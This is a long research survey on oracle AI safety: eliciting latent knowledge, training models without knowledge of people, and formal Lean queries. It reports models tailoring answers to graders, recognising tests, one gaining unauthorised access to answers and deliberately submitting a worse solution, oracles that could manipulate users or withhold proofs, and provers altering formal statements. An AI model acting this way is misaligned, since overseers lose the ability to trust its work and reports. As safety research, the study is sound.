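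Better labels help only up to a point. A person who tampered with the vault could label the footage accurately, even where an ordinary viewer would miss the tampering. Those labels would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the best reasoning a human could do. The second reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposed solutions, considers rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A dishonest reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a human could not rule out.

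Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, and drop a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. They don't claim that real systems will usually become human simulators. If an oracle did become one, engineers who asked it whether a bridge was safe would get their own opinion back and mistake it for independent confirmation.

Researchers can also look for a system's knowledge directly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find patterns that track the truth even when the model's stated answer is false. Researchers had reported that a similar probe could detect deliberately planted bad behaviour, scoring 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. But Wen and colleagues found that a probe of this type did little better than guessing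 on the errors that training on approval had produced.

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (June 2021), Christiano had earlier considered whether it would be easier to get honest answers from a system that knew too little about people to predict what they would say. He concluded that this probably wasn't a good solution. The objects people make reveal how they think, so some information would leak. Worse, training a system to answer people's questions already gives it enough information to work out how they understand the world. He was also uneasy about any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system, which he compared to "security through obscurity". He preferred methods that would still work if the system had a good model of people, though he was open to returning to the idea if everything else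 failed.

Even confirming that a system is ignorant of people is difficult. One test, raised in the discussion of the post, is to train a second system to extract facts about people from the first one's internal states. The test would be informative only if the second system did not already know those facts, but it would tend to learn them during that training.

### Tailoring answers to the grader

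Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on what they think will score well in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved before any safety training, at different points in a training process where an automated grader scored the model's work. A model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers distinguished the two by changing what the model believed.

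One copy of o3 was trained on thousands of made-up articles and memos in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. Another copy was trained on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then worked on a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model also became more likely to side with the grader over users or leadership on trivial matters of coding style, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks.

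The grader was a program, the tasks involved coding, and the figures are not for the version of o3 that OpenAI released. An oracle that answers ordinary questions might behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can make a model increasingly sensitive to what its checker rewards, even if nobody intends it, and that a model that behaves honestly under one grader can stop doing so when its beliefs about the grader change.

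Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. Some models did this. One sided with users over the grader because, according to its written reasoning, graders would reward that choice. A model can therefore also tailor its answers on tests meant to detect tailoring. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that leading models occasionally write that somebody may be testing them. The rate is extremely low, but it is only a lower bound on how often they recognise a test, since a model can recognise one without writing so.

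Some evidence suggests that models do take their checkers into account. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

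## Answerers restricted to technical subjects

Builders design a domain-restricted answerer to know about only a limited subject, such as physics, and to answer questions only on that subject. A system that knew nothing about graders could not tailor its answers to one, which is much of the appeal of this design. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2012 that such oracles would be less risky if somebody could verify that the limit held. Later versions differ in what the builders restrict and how they would check the restriction.

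### STEM AI and the behaviourist genie

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described one version, STEM AI, in a 2020 survey of eleven proposals for building advanced AI safely. Builders would train a system only on problems from science, technology, engineering and mathematics, then inspect its inner workings to check that its reasoning stayed within those fields. The inspection is necessary because a capable system might infer things it was never taught.

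The behaviourist genie, which Yudkowsky proposed on Arbital, could think about most subjects but could use only certain approved models of minds. The name alludes to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour without discussing what went on inside people's heads. Such a genie might treat commuters as a flow of 4,000 people an hour through a station, but it could not consider their opinions of the mayor.

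Arbital describes two ways to build such an AI. In the first, the AI may be able to rewrite itself, and it monitors its own work. When a problem is about to involve minds, the AI must notice this and pass the problem to the approved models. It therefore needs a reliable way to tell when it is modelling a person, which for Arbital includes modelling anything that people even partly affect. This covers much of engineering, since the load on a bridge depends on when drivers go to work, and the price of nickel depends on what buyers expect. The approved models must also be simple enough that they clearly could not be conscious, and the restriction must survive any changes the AI makes to itself.

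In the second, the AI cannot improve itself, its builders understand every algorithm in it, and they have deliberately left it poor at modelling people. They approve each new subject before the AI starts on it, so they could prevent most manipulation by never approving manipulation as a subject. Arbital warns that this would take constant vigilance, particularly if the AI tried to start a new line of thought about people every second and somebody had to check each one. If each check took a minute, sixty people would have to be checking at once. This approach also doesn't suit large neural networks, because their methods come from training and their builders only partly understand them.

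Either kind of genie still has to understand what its programmers are asking for. Arbital concedes that the restriction would rule out several obvious ways of working out what people value, even just to interpret commands. This is presumably why it suggests an exception that would let the AI model some of its programmers' intentions in more detail, though not well enough to manipulate them.

Such a model would still allow small manipulations, as at the station. An oracle owned by a steelmaker could leave out a rival's cheaper alloy if it knew that engineers wanted affordable alloys, but that knowledge would not help it much to persuade an engineer to connect it to the internet.

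### Traces of people in technical questions

Builders who keep psychology out of the training may still let in information about people through the tasks. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call the result an implicit human model and list it among the reasons human models are hard to avoid. Even puzzles contain information about whoever set them. A sudoku, for example, has exactly one solution because solvers dislike guessing, so a system trained on thousands of sudokus could learn a small fact about what people enjoy.

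Ordinary objects contain similar information. A vase still standing in a busy room suggests that the people there take care not to knock it over. Kumar and Garrabrant mention work by Shah and others on deliberately using such clues to learn what people want.

Questions put to an oracle would reveal much more about the questioner than a sudoku does. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, and each bit can halve the number of people who fit the description. Twenty bits can therefore pick out one person in about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). An engineer who consulted an oracle for a month could easily reveal twenty such facts, including the climate at the site, the size of the budget and how close the deadline was.

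But an oracle that can identify its questioner may still not know how to influence them. It might infer that the questioner was building a small turbine in a cold port and was short of money. To turn this into a response model, it would also need to know how people who are short of money tend to behave. In the political persuasion experiments, too, general knowledge of people mattered far more than personal details. Builders probably can't stop questions from revealing things about the questioner, but they might be able to withhold the general knowledge that makes those clues useful.

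### Removing a subject from a language model

An oracle that takes questions in ordinary English has to learn English, in practice from text that people wrote. Its builders would then have to remove its knowledge about people, either by deleting text before training or by altering the system afterwards. Researchers have tried both methods, though mostly to remove knowledge of other subjects.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two words from a list of specialist terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. When the filtered models rated each possible answer to a question about this biology separately,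 they did no better than guessing. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not drop noticeably.

Part of the difficulty lay in the test. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original version, where guessing scores 25%. This is probably because the question writers spelled out the right answers more carefully than the wrong ones, so it is another case of a technical task revealing something about the people who wrote it. The researchers dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone.

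The ignorance was also hard to undo. When the researchers trained the filtered models further on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about the missing subject, the models resisted learning it more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This matters for an oracle because its owners will probably go on training it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, although good text on a dangerous subject may be expensive to collect.

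The researchers then prepared 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial for one who had read a short scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but left the models able to use them when they were supplied.

An oracle can learn about people from the question itself. Someone who asks how to divide up a project and attaches two years of emails from a difficult colleague has given the system a detailed account of that colleague. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of an unwanted topic, stopped models from using abstracts on that topic, but none of the defences worked when the abstracts were combined with further training. Circuit breaking would also be awkward to apply to knowledge of people, because an oracle that couldn't use what a question revealed about the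 questioner's purpose would interpret the question literally.

O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in a model that uses only the information it is given. Its owners could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give access only to users they trusted. Similarly, planners could give an otherwise ignorant oracle a survey of passengers for one transit design and withhold the survey for every other task.

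Filtering may work much less well for knowledge of people than it did for biology. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. A filter could probably remove much of the precise knowledge of people, such as sales techniques, research on biased judgement and the biographies of particular officials. But the knowledge that someone who asks about closing time probably wants to visit comes from almost everything people write, so removing it would leave very little text from which to learn English.

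A finer filter reduces the loss but doesn't solve this problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability just as much, with less damage to other abilities. Across a hundredfold range of model sizes, the filtering worked better on larger models. For the largest, learning medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing power as it did without filtering.

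This is encouraging, because one might have expected a larger model to fill the gaps from the remaining data. The researchers could also still train filtered models to respond appropriately to medical questions. But medicine has its own vocabulary, while the words that reveal how people think include everyday ones such as "wants", "hopes" and "because".

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, altered trained models to study reasoning about minds directly. They wanted to find out where this ability comes from, not to make a model safer. In one of their test stories, Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and she reads the label without looking inside. A model passes if it completes one sentence with what the bag contains and another with what Sam believes it contains.

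The researchers estimated how much each parameter mattered for such stories and excluded those that also mattered for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced the most sensitive remaining parameters with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters, or 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, substantially lowered the scores of models that use rotary position embedding, a common way to track word order. Changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters had no such effect.

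The damage to these models went beyond reasoning about minds. They still predicted ordinary text about as well as before, but they were worse at repeating a passage accurately, and most also did worse on a broad exam of knowledge and understanding. The researchers traced the damage to the way the models keep track of word order. A reader who loses track of who looked in the bag will fail the story about Sam even if they understand belief. The overwritten parameters may therefore have served a general reading skill that the stories need.

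This makes the study weak evidence that reasoning about minds is inseparable from understanding language, but it shows that an apparently precise removal can damage things builders want to keep. The result also depends on the type of model. Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use rotary position embedding, did better on the stories after the same treatment.

It is easiest to believe that a system is ignorant of people when it has never read human writing. A program can learn Go by playing against itself, and in a 2021 discussion with Shah, Garrabrant gave a Go program as an example of an AI that doesn't model people. But a program that has learned only Go can't read a question in English.

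### What the restriction costs

Kumar and Garrabrant asked how people could use a system to bring about a better future if it was superb at proving theorems or assembling materials atom by atom but knew nothing of human values. Giving everyone access to such a system would not obviously lead to a world that reflected what they cared about. People would first have to turn useful tasks into exact instructions that made no reference to what people want, either by themselves or with help from systems that also lacked models of humans.

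A choice between two transit routes illustrates how much of this work people could do. Suppose a direct route takes 40 minutes and a route with one change takes 32. An oracle that knew only about vehicles and timetables would recommend the faster route. But if passengers dislike a change as much as ten extra minutes of travel, that route feels like 42 minutes, and the direct one is better. The planners can correct the oracle by supplying that one number. By a broad definition, the number is a human model, but it would be almost useless for manipulating anyone.

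The planners would need many more such numbers, and they would forget some. They might leave out how people feel about empty stations at night, or the hospital workers whose shift ends after the last train. Kumar and Garrabrant note that explicit instructions usually omit things people care about, which is one reason researchers have turned to vaguer instructions and left the machine to work out the details. An oracle with a good model of passengers could ask about the hospital, but without that model it would produce an excellent design for requirements that left those workers out.

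Some questions lose very little under the restriction and others cannot survive it.

| Question | What the answer requires about people | What an oracle without human models could do |
|---|---|---|
| Which alloy survives 900 degrees? | Almost nothing | Answer it |
| What shape will this protein take? | Nothing | Answer it |
| Which compound will shrink this tumour? | Which side effects patients would accept | Predict the effects, and leave doctors and patients to weigh them |
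| How should the city lay out its transit system? | Where people travel and what they will put up with | Plan tunnels and timetables, using figures from the planners |
| What will a new payroll tax do to employment? | How employers and workers react | Very little |
| Should I take the job in Aberdeen? | What this person hopes for | Nothing useful |

Shah gave a general argument for expecting the loss to be large. He summarised it in the Alignment Newsletter, which he edited, and set it out at length in a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. He considered how many bits of information it would take to pick out the behaviour people want from all the ways an AI could behave. If a city wanted one of a million possible layouts for a transit system, the oracle would need about 20 bits to identify it. With only 15, it would still have about 32 layouts to choose from. A general preference for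 plans that change the world as little as possible supplies some bits, but Shah thought relatively few. In his view the most useful systems will be those that get the most bits and interpret them correctly, and a system that does so already understands people very well, even if nobody gave it an explicit model of them.

Shah's argument is sound if a human model means any information about what people want. But he groups knowledge of what passengers like with knowledge of which mistakes reviewers miss, as he does in his objection to independent audits. For a narrow question about steel, physics determines most of the answer, and the questioner can supply the rest. The argument is stronger for a system meant to help with anything. Shah compared the voice assistant Siri, which he thought relied on hand-written rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*, who is useful because she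 understands the person she is talking to.

Shah also predicted that people would build systems with human models if systems without them were less useful. Paul Christiano, the Arbital commenter who called a failure triggered by thinking about people a "super scary bug", made the same prediction more strongly. He said it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much effectiveness for safety. He thought they would do so only if every other reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and either one well-coordinated group controlled the world or the whole world became well coordinated.

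Shah also thought developers could accept the loss if there were strong global coordination, or if a single developer were so far ahead that it could use its AI to prevent anyone else from building something more dangerous. He thought the second situation was unlikely and would be very hard to exploit without human models, because the AI could not predict how society would react to anything it did. People would have to devise the plan themselves and use the AI only for particular technologies.

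These objections apply to a company that has to choose between a general assistant and the same assistant without any knowledge of people. They don't apply where a narrow system is the best tool. DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical building blocks, and scientists use it because it does this very well. Leaving out knowledge of people did not make it less useful. However, such a program adds no protection against a general assistant built by the same company.

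### The case for an AI that does only physics

Garrabrant made three tentative claims in favour of physics-only systems. It might be possible to build a very capable AI that only solves problems in physics and similar fields. Building it might be safer than building an AI that models people. And it might be enough to "save the world", by which he meant, roughly, getting humanity safely past the arrival of superintelligence. He gave the second claim a moderate probability and the third a small one, but he thought the chance that all three were true was high enough to deserve a lot of attention.

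Shah said he was slightly more pessimistic about each claim. Small differences compound when all three claims have to be true. For illustration, if each independently had a one in three chance, the plan would work one time in 27, and at one in four, one time in 64. These numbers matter less than how the plan compares with its rivals. Shah guessed that his preferred approach, human feedback on an AI's reasoning, was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

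On the first claim, Shah offered AlphaFold as proof that AI can do superhuman scientific work without modelling people. Garrabrant did not dispute the example, but they disagreed about how far it generalises. Shah would have bet that an AI couldn't be trained to reason well across all of science without learning from people. Such a system would need something like evolution to discover how to reason, and he thought copying people would be much easier. Garrabrant replied that designers could give a system sound principles of decision-making without having it study the people who worked them out. He also doubted that the way people actually make decisions was a much better guide than their ideas about how to make them well. Shah disagreed but wasn't confident.

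Garrabrant illustrated the third claim with a scenario he called silly. A physics AI would turn Jupiter into a computer and invent a way to scan human brains, and the computer would then run copies of people who could work through hard questions together. One listener proposed copying safety researchers and giving them a century of simulated time in five real minutes. Another doubted that a system unable to deal with people could compete with one that could, and found the brain-scanning example helpful but not wholly convincing. A third pointed out that a group that took control of the world with new technology would still have to make AI safe afterwards.

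Shah's main doubt about the second claim concerned what would happen as the system became more capable. He mostly accepted that an AI somewhat smarter than people could not successfully turn on them if it had never learned about them. But a far more intelligent system with its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people, and it could learn about them very quickly. At that level, Shah was much more afraid of an AI trained only on science than of one trained with human feedback, because he hoped the feedback would have taught the latter to do what people wanted. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on a physics-only system forever. He saw it as a way to reach a safer position, from which people could work out how to build their values into more powerful machines.

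The restriction might also have to cover reasoning about agents in general, meaning anything that pursues goals. An audience member asked whether such reasoning was safe, since a system might use it against whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Shah thought anyone attempting the restriction should probably exclude this reasoning too. Garrabrant found it less frightening than reasoning about people but still frightening, and he worried that very powerful problem-solving might be impossible without it. Excluding it would also exclude a large part of engineering, because someone who designs a lock has to think about a person who wants to open it.

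Despite his doubts, Shah thought it worth steering AI towards work that needs little knowledge of people, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. AlphaFold fits that advice, and it doesn't have to interpret a questioner's words. A biologist gives it a string of letters, one for each building block of the protein, and the string means the same thing whoever types it.

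## Questions asked in a formal language

AlphaFold's strings of letters can describe only proteins. Other formal languages can express most of mathematics and much of engineering, so designers might hope for a much broader oracle that still never has to work out what its questioner means. Explicit rules fix the meaning of a question in such a language, called a formal query, and a simple program called a proof checker can verify the answer.

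### How rules replace interpretation

Students of mathematics learn that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A continuous function has no jumps, and a compact set of numbers is bounded and includes its own edges, like all the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics that a computer can check, the theorem looks like this:

```
theorem max_exists (K : Set ℝ) (compact : IsCompact K)
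    (hasMember : K.Nonempty)
    (f : ℝ → ℝ) (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The assumptions, which come before the final colon, are that K is a nonempty compact set of real numbers and that f is a function continuous on K. The last line is the claim that K contains some x such that f(y) is no larger than f(x) for every y in K. Mathlib, a library that Lean's users maintain, defines terms such as "IsCompact", so the query means the same thing whether a student or a bridge engineer types it.

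A proof is a series of steps, each applying a permitted rule to what came before, and the proof checker checks them one at a time. Finding a proof can take centuries, but checking it is easy. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a 300-line checker for another formal language, with a running time that grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

The checker works the same way whatever the proof's author intended, and it does not have the kind of blind spots that the transit judges had. An oracle that answers with proofs can therefore know a lot about people without making its answers harder to check. This matters because the strongest theorem provers include language models that learned from human writing.

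The protection works only if someone makes sure the question stays the same. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports that ordinary AI provers frequently modify the formal statement they are supposed to prove. Lean also lets users add assumptions or leave gaps in a proof, so a careful check includes listing everything the proof assumes.

### The Zermelo–Fraenkel oracle

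Yudkowsky took this design to an extreme in a dialogue between Alice, who thinks question-answering systems are safe, and Bob, who doubts it. Alice begins with a computer sealed in a chamber on the Moon, with only a radio link for its answers. Bob replies that it could manipulate the people who read them. Alice offers to tell it nothing about people, and Bob says it might deduce a lot from its own code. She then limits its answers to a few bits and has it choose the better of two policies, but Bob doesn't trust its choice.

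Finally, she has the oracle send proofs of theorems chosen in advance to a checker, which outputs a single 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it. The proofs use Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms about sets from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Bob agrees that the whole system might work, but complains that it is now useless.

Arbital's *Safe but useless* generalises his complaint to any safety measure that works only when its designers push it so far that the AI can do nothing valuable. The article compares the result to scissors wrapped in so much foam rubber that they can cut only clay. Anyone defending the scissors has to name something very useful that people can do by cutting clay.

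The article also points out that people could trust a "yes" from this oracle but not its silence, since it could hold back a proof it had found. If engineers submitted two provable theorems, each stating that a different reactor design cannot overheat, the oracle could steer them toward one design by proving only that theorem, without giving a false answer. To do this deliberately, it would need some idea of how the engineers planned to use the proofs, which the theorems alone may not reveal.

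The first part of Bob's objection is that choosing what to prove is most of the work. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable. Bob answers that his own field, the mathematics of AI safety, rarely needs to know whether a given statement is a theorem. He guesses that such an oracle would have put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but his own perhaps a week or a month.

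An oracle that suggests theorems has more room to influence people than one that only answers yes or no. Choosing one theorem from a list of 1,000 conveys about ten bits, compared with one bit for a yes or no, and a page of freely written definitions can convey thousands. The proof checker doesn't examine these choices, because it confirms only that the theorem follows from the axioms. For example, an oracle could propose a bridge with a valid proof that it will carry 4,000 cars, but the theorem might not account for wind.

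### Answers in Lean, 2025 and 2026

AI systems now answer formal queries well enough to test both parts of the objection. Many of their successes are on problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In January 2026, Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős problem #728* described what he called the first of these problems that people regarded as fully resolved by AI on its own. The system combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic. It produced a Lean proof, which Sothanaphan translated into ordinary mathematics so that more people could read it.

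Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open Erdős problems, according to *AlphaProof Nexus solves open Erdős problems*, an entry on the link-listing site Backlist. Backlist's *AI-driven formal proof search for open Erdős problems* puts the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten results that an unreleased model had found using about $2,000 worth of computing in total. The model also wrote a Lean proof of each result. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that on 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts after posing roughly 4,000 problems to a model. The manuscripts covered 372 groups of results, or about one group for every eleven problems posed.

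In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. One shows that a large part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis could fail contains no counterexamples. Its manuscript is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the relevant function, so a reader can quickly check that it means what it should.

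More than half of the results had no such proof. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A proof checker rejects a step that a wrong sign makes invalid.

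In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalised share at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but worried about errors in those without Lean proofs.

Bob's first claim looks too strong for mathematics. An oracle that could only prove or disprove given statements would have been very useful to people who already had thousands of good questions. But those questions had taken decades to accumulate, and people still did much of the work of choosing among them. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, built a benchmark from 68 Erdős problems written in Lean, which models must prove or disprove. Bloom selected problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. All 68 were open when Epoch first put the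 benchmark together in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard.

There is also a hint of the second part of the objection. Several mathematicians suggested that the model itself had posed some of the questions in the October release, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of questions so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose part of what mathematicians read that month. Nobody has suggested that it chose the questions with any aim beyond solving problems, and a list of conjectures in geometry gives little scope for manipulation, though a list of theorems about the safety of AI designs would give more.

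A verified proof can also be uninformative. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted an oracle's answers to be informative as well as true, and a proof checker tests only for truth. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, had simplified his own work. But he did not know whether anyone understood it, and nobody had yet verified it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. The summary also reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude, and that researchers have since verified it. Alpöge said that answers now often come before explanations.

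Even in mathematics, some questions cannot yet be stated in a formal language. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing Lean statements, without proofs, of the main theorems from 50 of the 207 papers the journal had published since 2020. AI systems, sometimes with human help, produced accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 within about seven weeks. The other 157 theorems are harder to state. In several large areas of geometry and algebra, Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, lacks so many definitions that people often cannot state the theorems. An oracle that accepted only Lean would therefore exclude most of the journal's main theorems for now.

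### What Erdős wrote, and what he may have meant

The problem of literal reading returns when somebody writes the formal query. In a well-documented case from November 2025, Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 124 within hours, and the checker accepted it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads work on formalisation, responded on a forum for Lean users that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right before anyone got excited (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn, 2025).

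The problem concerns whole-number bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, given such bases, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from a list of their powers, with each entry used at most once. Erdős published two versions of this question.

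| | 1996 paper, with three co-authors | 1997 problem collections, Erdős alone |
|---|---|---|
| Powers on the list | Only from dᵏ upwards, with k at least 1 | All of them, including d⁰ = 1 |
| Condition on the bases | No divisor common to all of them | None |
| Aristotle's proof | Does not cover it | Settles it |

Including the 1s makes the problem easy. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list in increasing order begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. By Brown's criterion, if such a list starts with 1 and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. Here 3 is at most 1 + 3, 4 is at most 1 + 6, and 7 is at most 1 + 10.

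This always holds. Let x be the next entry. For each base d, the powers already listed are 1, d, d², …, dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is at least x. Their sum is (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over all the bases gives at least (x − 1) times the total of the fractions 1/(d − 1), and that total is at least 1. So the earlier entries add up to at least x − 1, as Brown's criterion requires.

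Without the 1s, the argument breaks down, because 5, 6, 8 and 15 cannot be made from 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and the later powers. The harder question is whether such gaps eventually stop for every suitable set of bases, however many small powers are missing. This question also needs the condition on divisors, because if every base were even, every remaining power would be even and no odd number could be made.

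Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found the proof. Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures in Lean now lists the two versions separately. Its *Erdős Problem 124* credits the easy version to Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle, and names no solver for the hard one.

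Aristotle had answered the question exactly as written, and Bloom confirmed that the formal statement matched what Erdős had asked in at least one place. It is less clear whether Erdős meant to ask it. Bloom thought Erdős might have had the 1996 version in mind and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. Bloom also found it strange that the 1996 paper did not mention such a simple argument if its four authors knew of it, which is weak evidence that they had overlooked it.

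Erdős died in 1996, so Bloom had to infer his goal from his habits and likely knowledge. Bloom had done this many times before. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that when Erdős had stated a problem unclearly, Bloom worked out the most sensible version for his website. The formal query was supposed to make a model of the human unnecessary, but Bloom relied on his own mental model of Erdős.

A second Erdős problem shows that the choice between formal versions can matter a great deal. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs among n points in the plane that are exactly one unit apart has an upper limit that grows only slightly faster than n. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, describes a short disproof by Alpöge, who showed that for arbitrarily large n some arrangements exceed the limit. That is the literal negation of the conjecture. But a public list of challenges has another formal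 version, which requires the number of pairs to exceed the limit by a fixed power of n, and the short disproof isn't strong enough for that. Somebody who asks an oracle whether the conjecture is false has to decide which version to ask about.

### How often formalisations go wrong

A missing or altered condition is a common error. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives two faulty versions of the theorem about maximums, both of which Lean accepts as well-formed statements. One omits the assumption that K has a member, which makes it false, because an empty set has no x to choose. The other reorders the last line to state that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) no larger than f(x). This is trivially true, since x can be y itself, even for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where there is no maximum. An oracle could prove this version in one line, and the proof checker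 would accept the proof.

Several groups have measured how often formal statements fail to match the originals.

| Source | What people or systems formalised | Unfaithful statements |
|---|---|---|
| Browning and colleagues | Theorems from leading papers, by hand, after expert review | 11 of 50 |
| *The Faithfulness Gap* | Graduate-level analysis, by AI | 19% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | Mathematical statements, by AI | 12 of 59 |
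| *LeanSide* | Correct steps in students' proofs, by AI | 18 of 1,038 |
| *LeanSide* | Incorrect steps in students' proofs, by AI | 22 of 117 |

The materials and standards differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. But in most rows roughly one statement in five was wrong, including the row where experts wrote and reviewed every line. Browning and colleagues found their 11 mistakes only by having AI models audit the finished files. They fixed all 11 before publishing, and nobody has found another since. They also report that a collection of 3,604 formal conjectures had needed 511 corrections of this kind.

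Human reviewers can miss errors that depend on a technical definition. The figure from *Beyond Compilation* (2026) is the majority verdict of human reviewers, and a later check found one more unfaithful statement among those they had passed. The statement used Lean's term "HasSum" for the sum of an infinite series. Over the real numbers, "HasSum" applies only to series that still converge when every term is made positive. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on has a sum in the ordinary sense but not in this one, so the formal theorem covered fewer series than the original.

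The audit by Browning and colleagues also found seven published theorems that were false as printed, nearly always for trivial reasons. One gives an upper limit for a quantity that is always above 0, and the limit is a multiple of the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the limit is 0 and the theorem fails. Expert readers presumably assume that ℓ is at least 2. In some fields, authors also use terms that have several definitions, such as "Fourier transform", and leave readers to infer which one applies. When the team couldn't tell, they asked the authors, much as an oracle might ask a clarifying question.

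*LeanSide* (2026) describes the opposite failure. The system formalises each step of a student's proof so that Lean can check it. A faulty step often would not compile, and the component that repairs such errors corrected the mathematics too, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning. A silent correction would help most questioners, but a student who wants to know whether a step is right needs it to be read literally.

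Errors of this kind matter more when the questions are hard. Suppose 20 of 100 formal queries about open problems are unfaithful, and an oracle can prove 10% of the faithful ones but half of the unfaithful ones, because a missing condition often makes a problem easy. It would prove 8 faithful statements and 10 unfaithful ones, so most of its apparent successes would answer questions nobody meant to ask. These figures are invented, but the effect does occur in milder forms. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some problems in a widely used benchmark had become much easier in translation, and that AI provers still received full credit for them.

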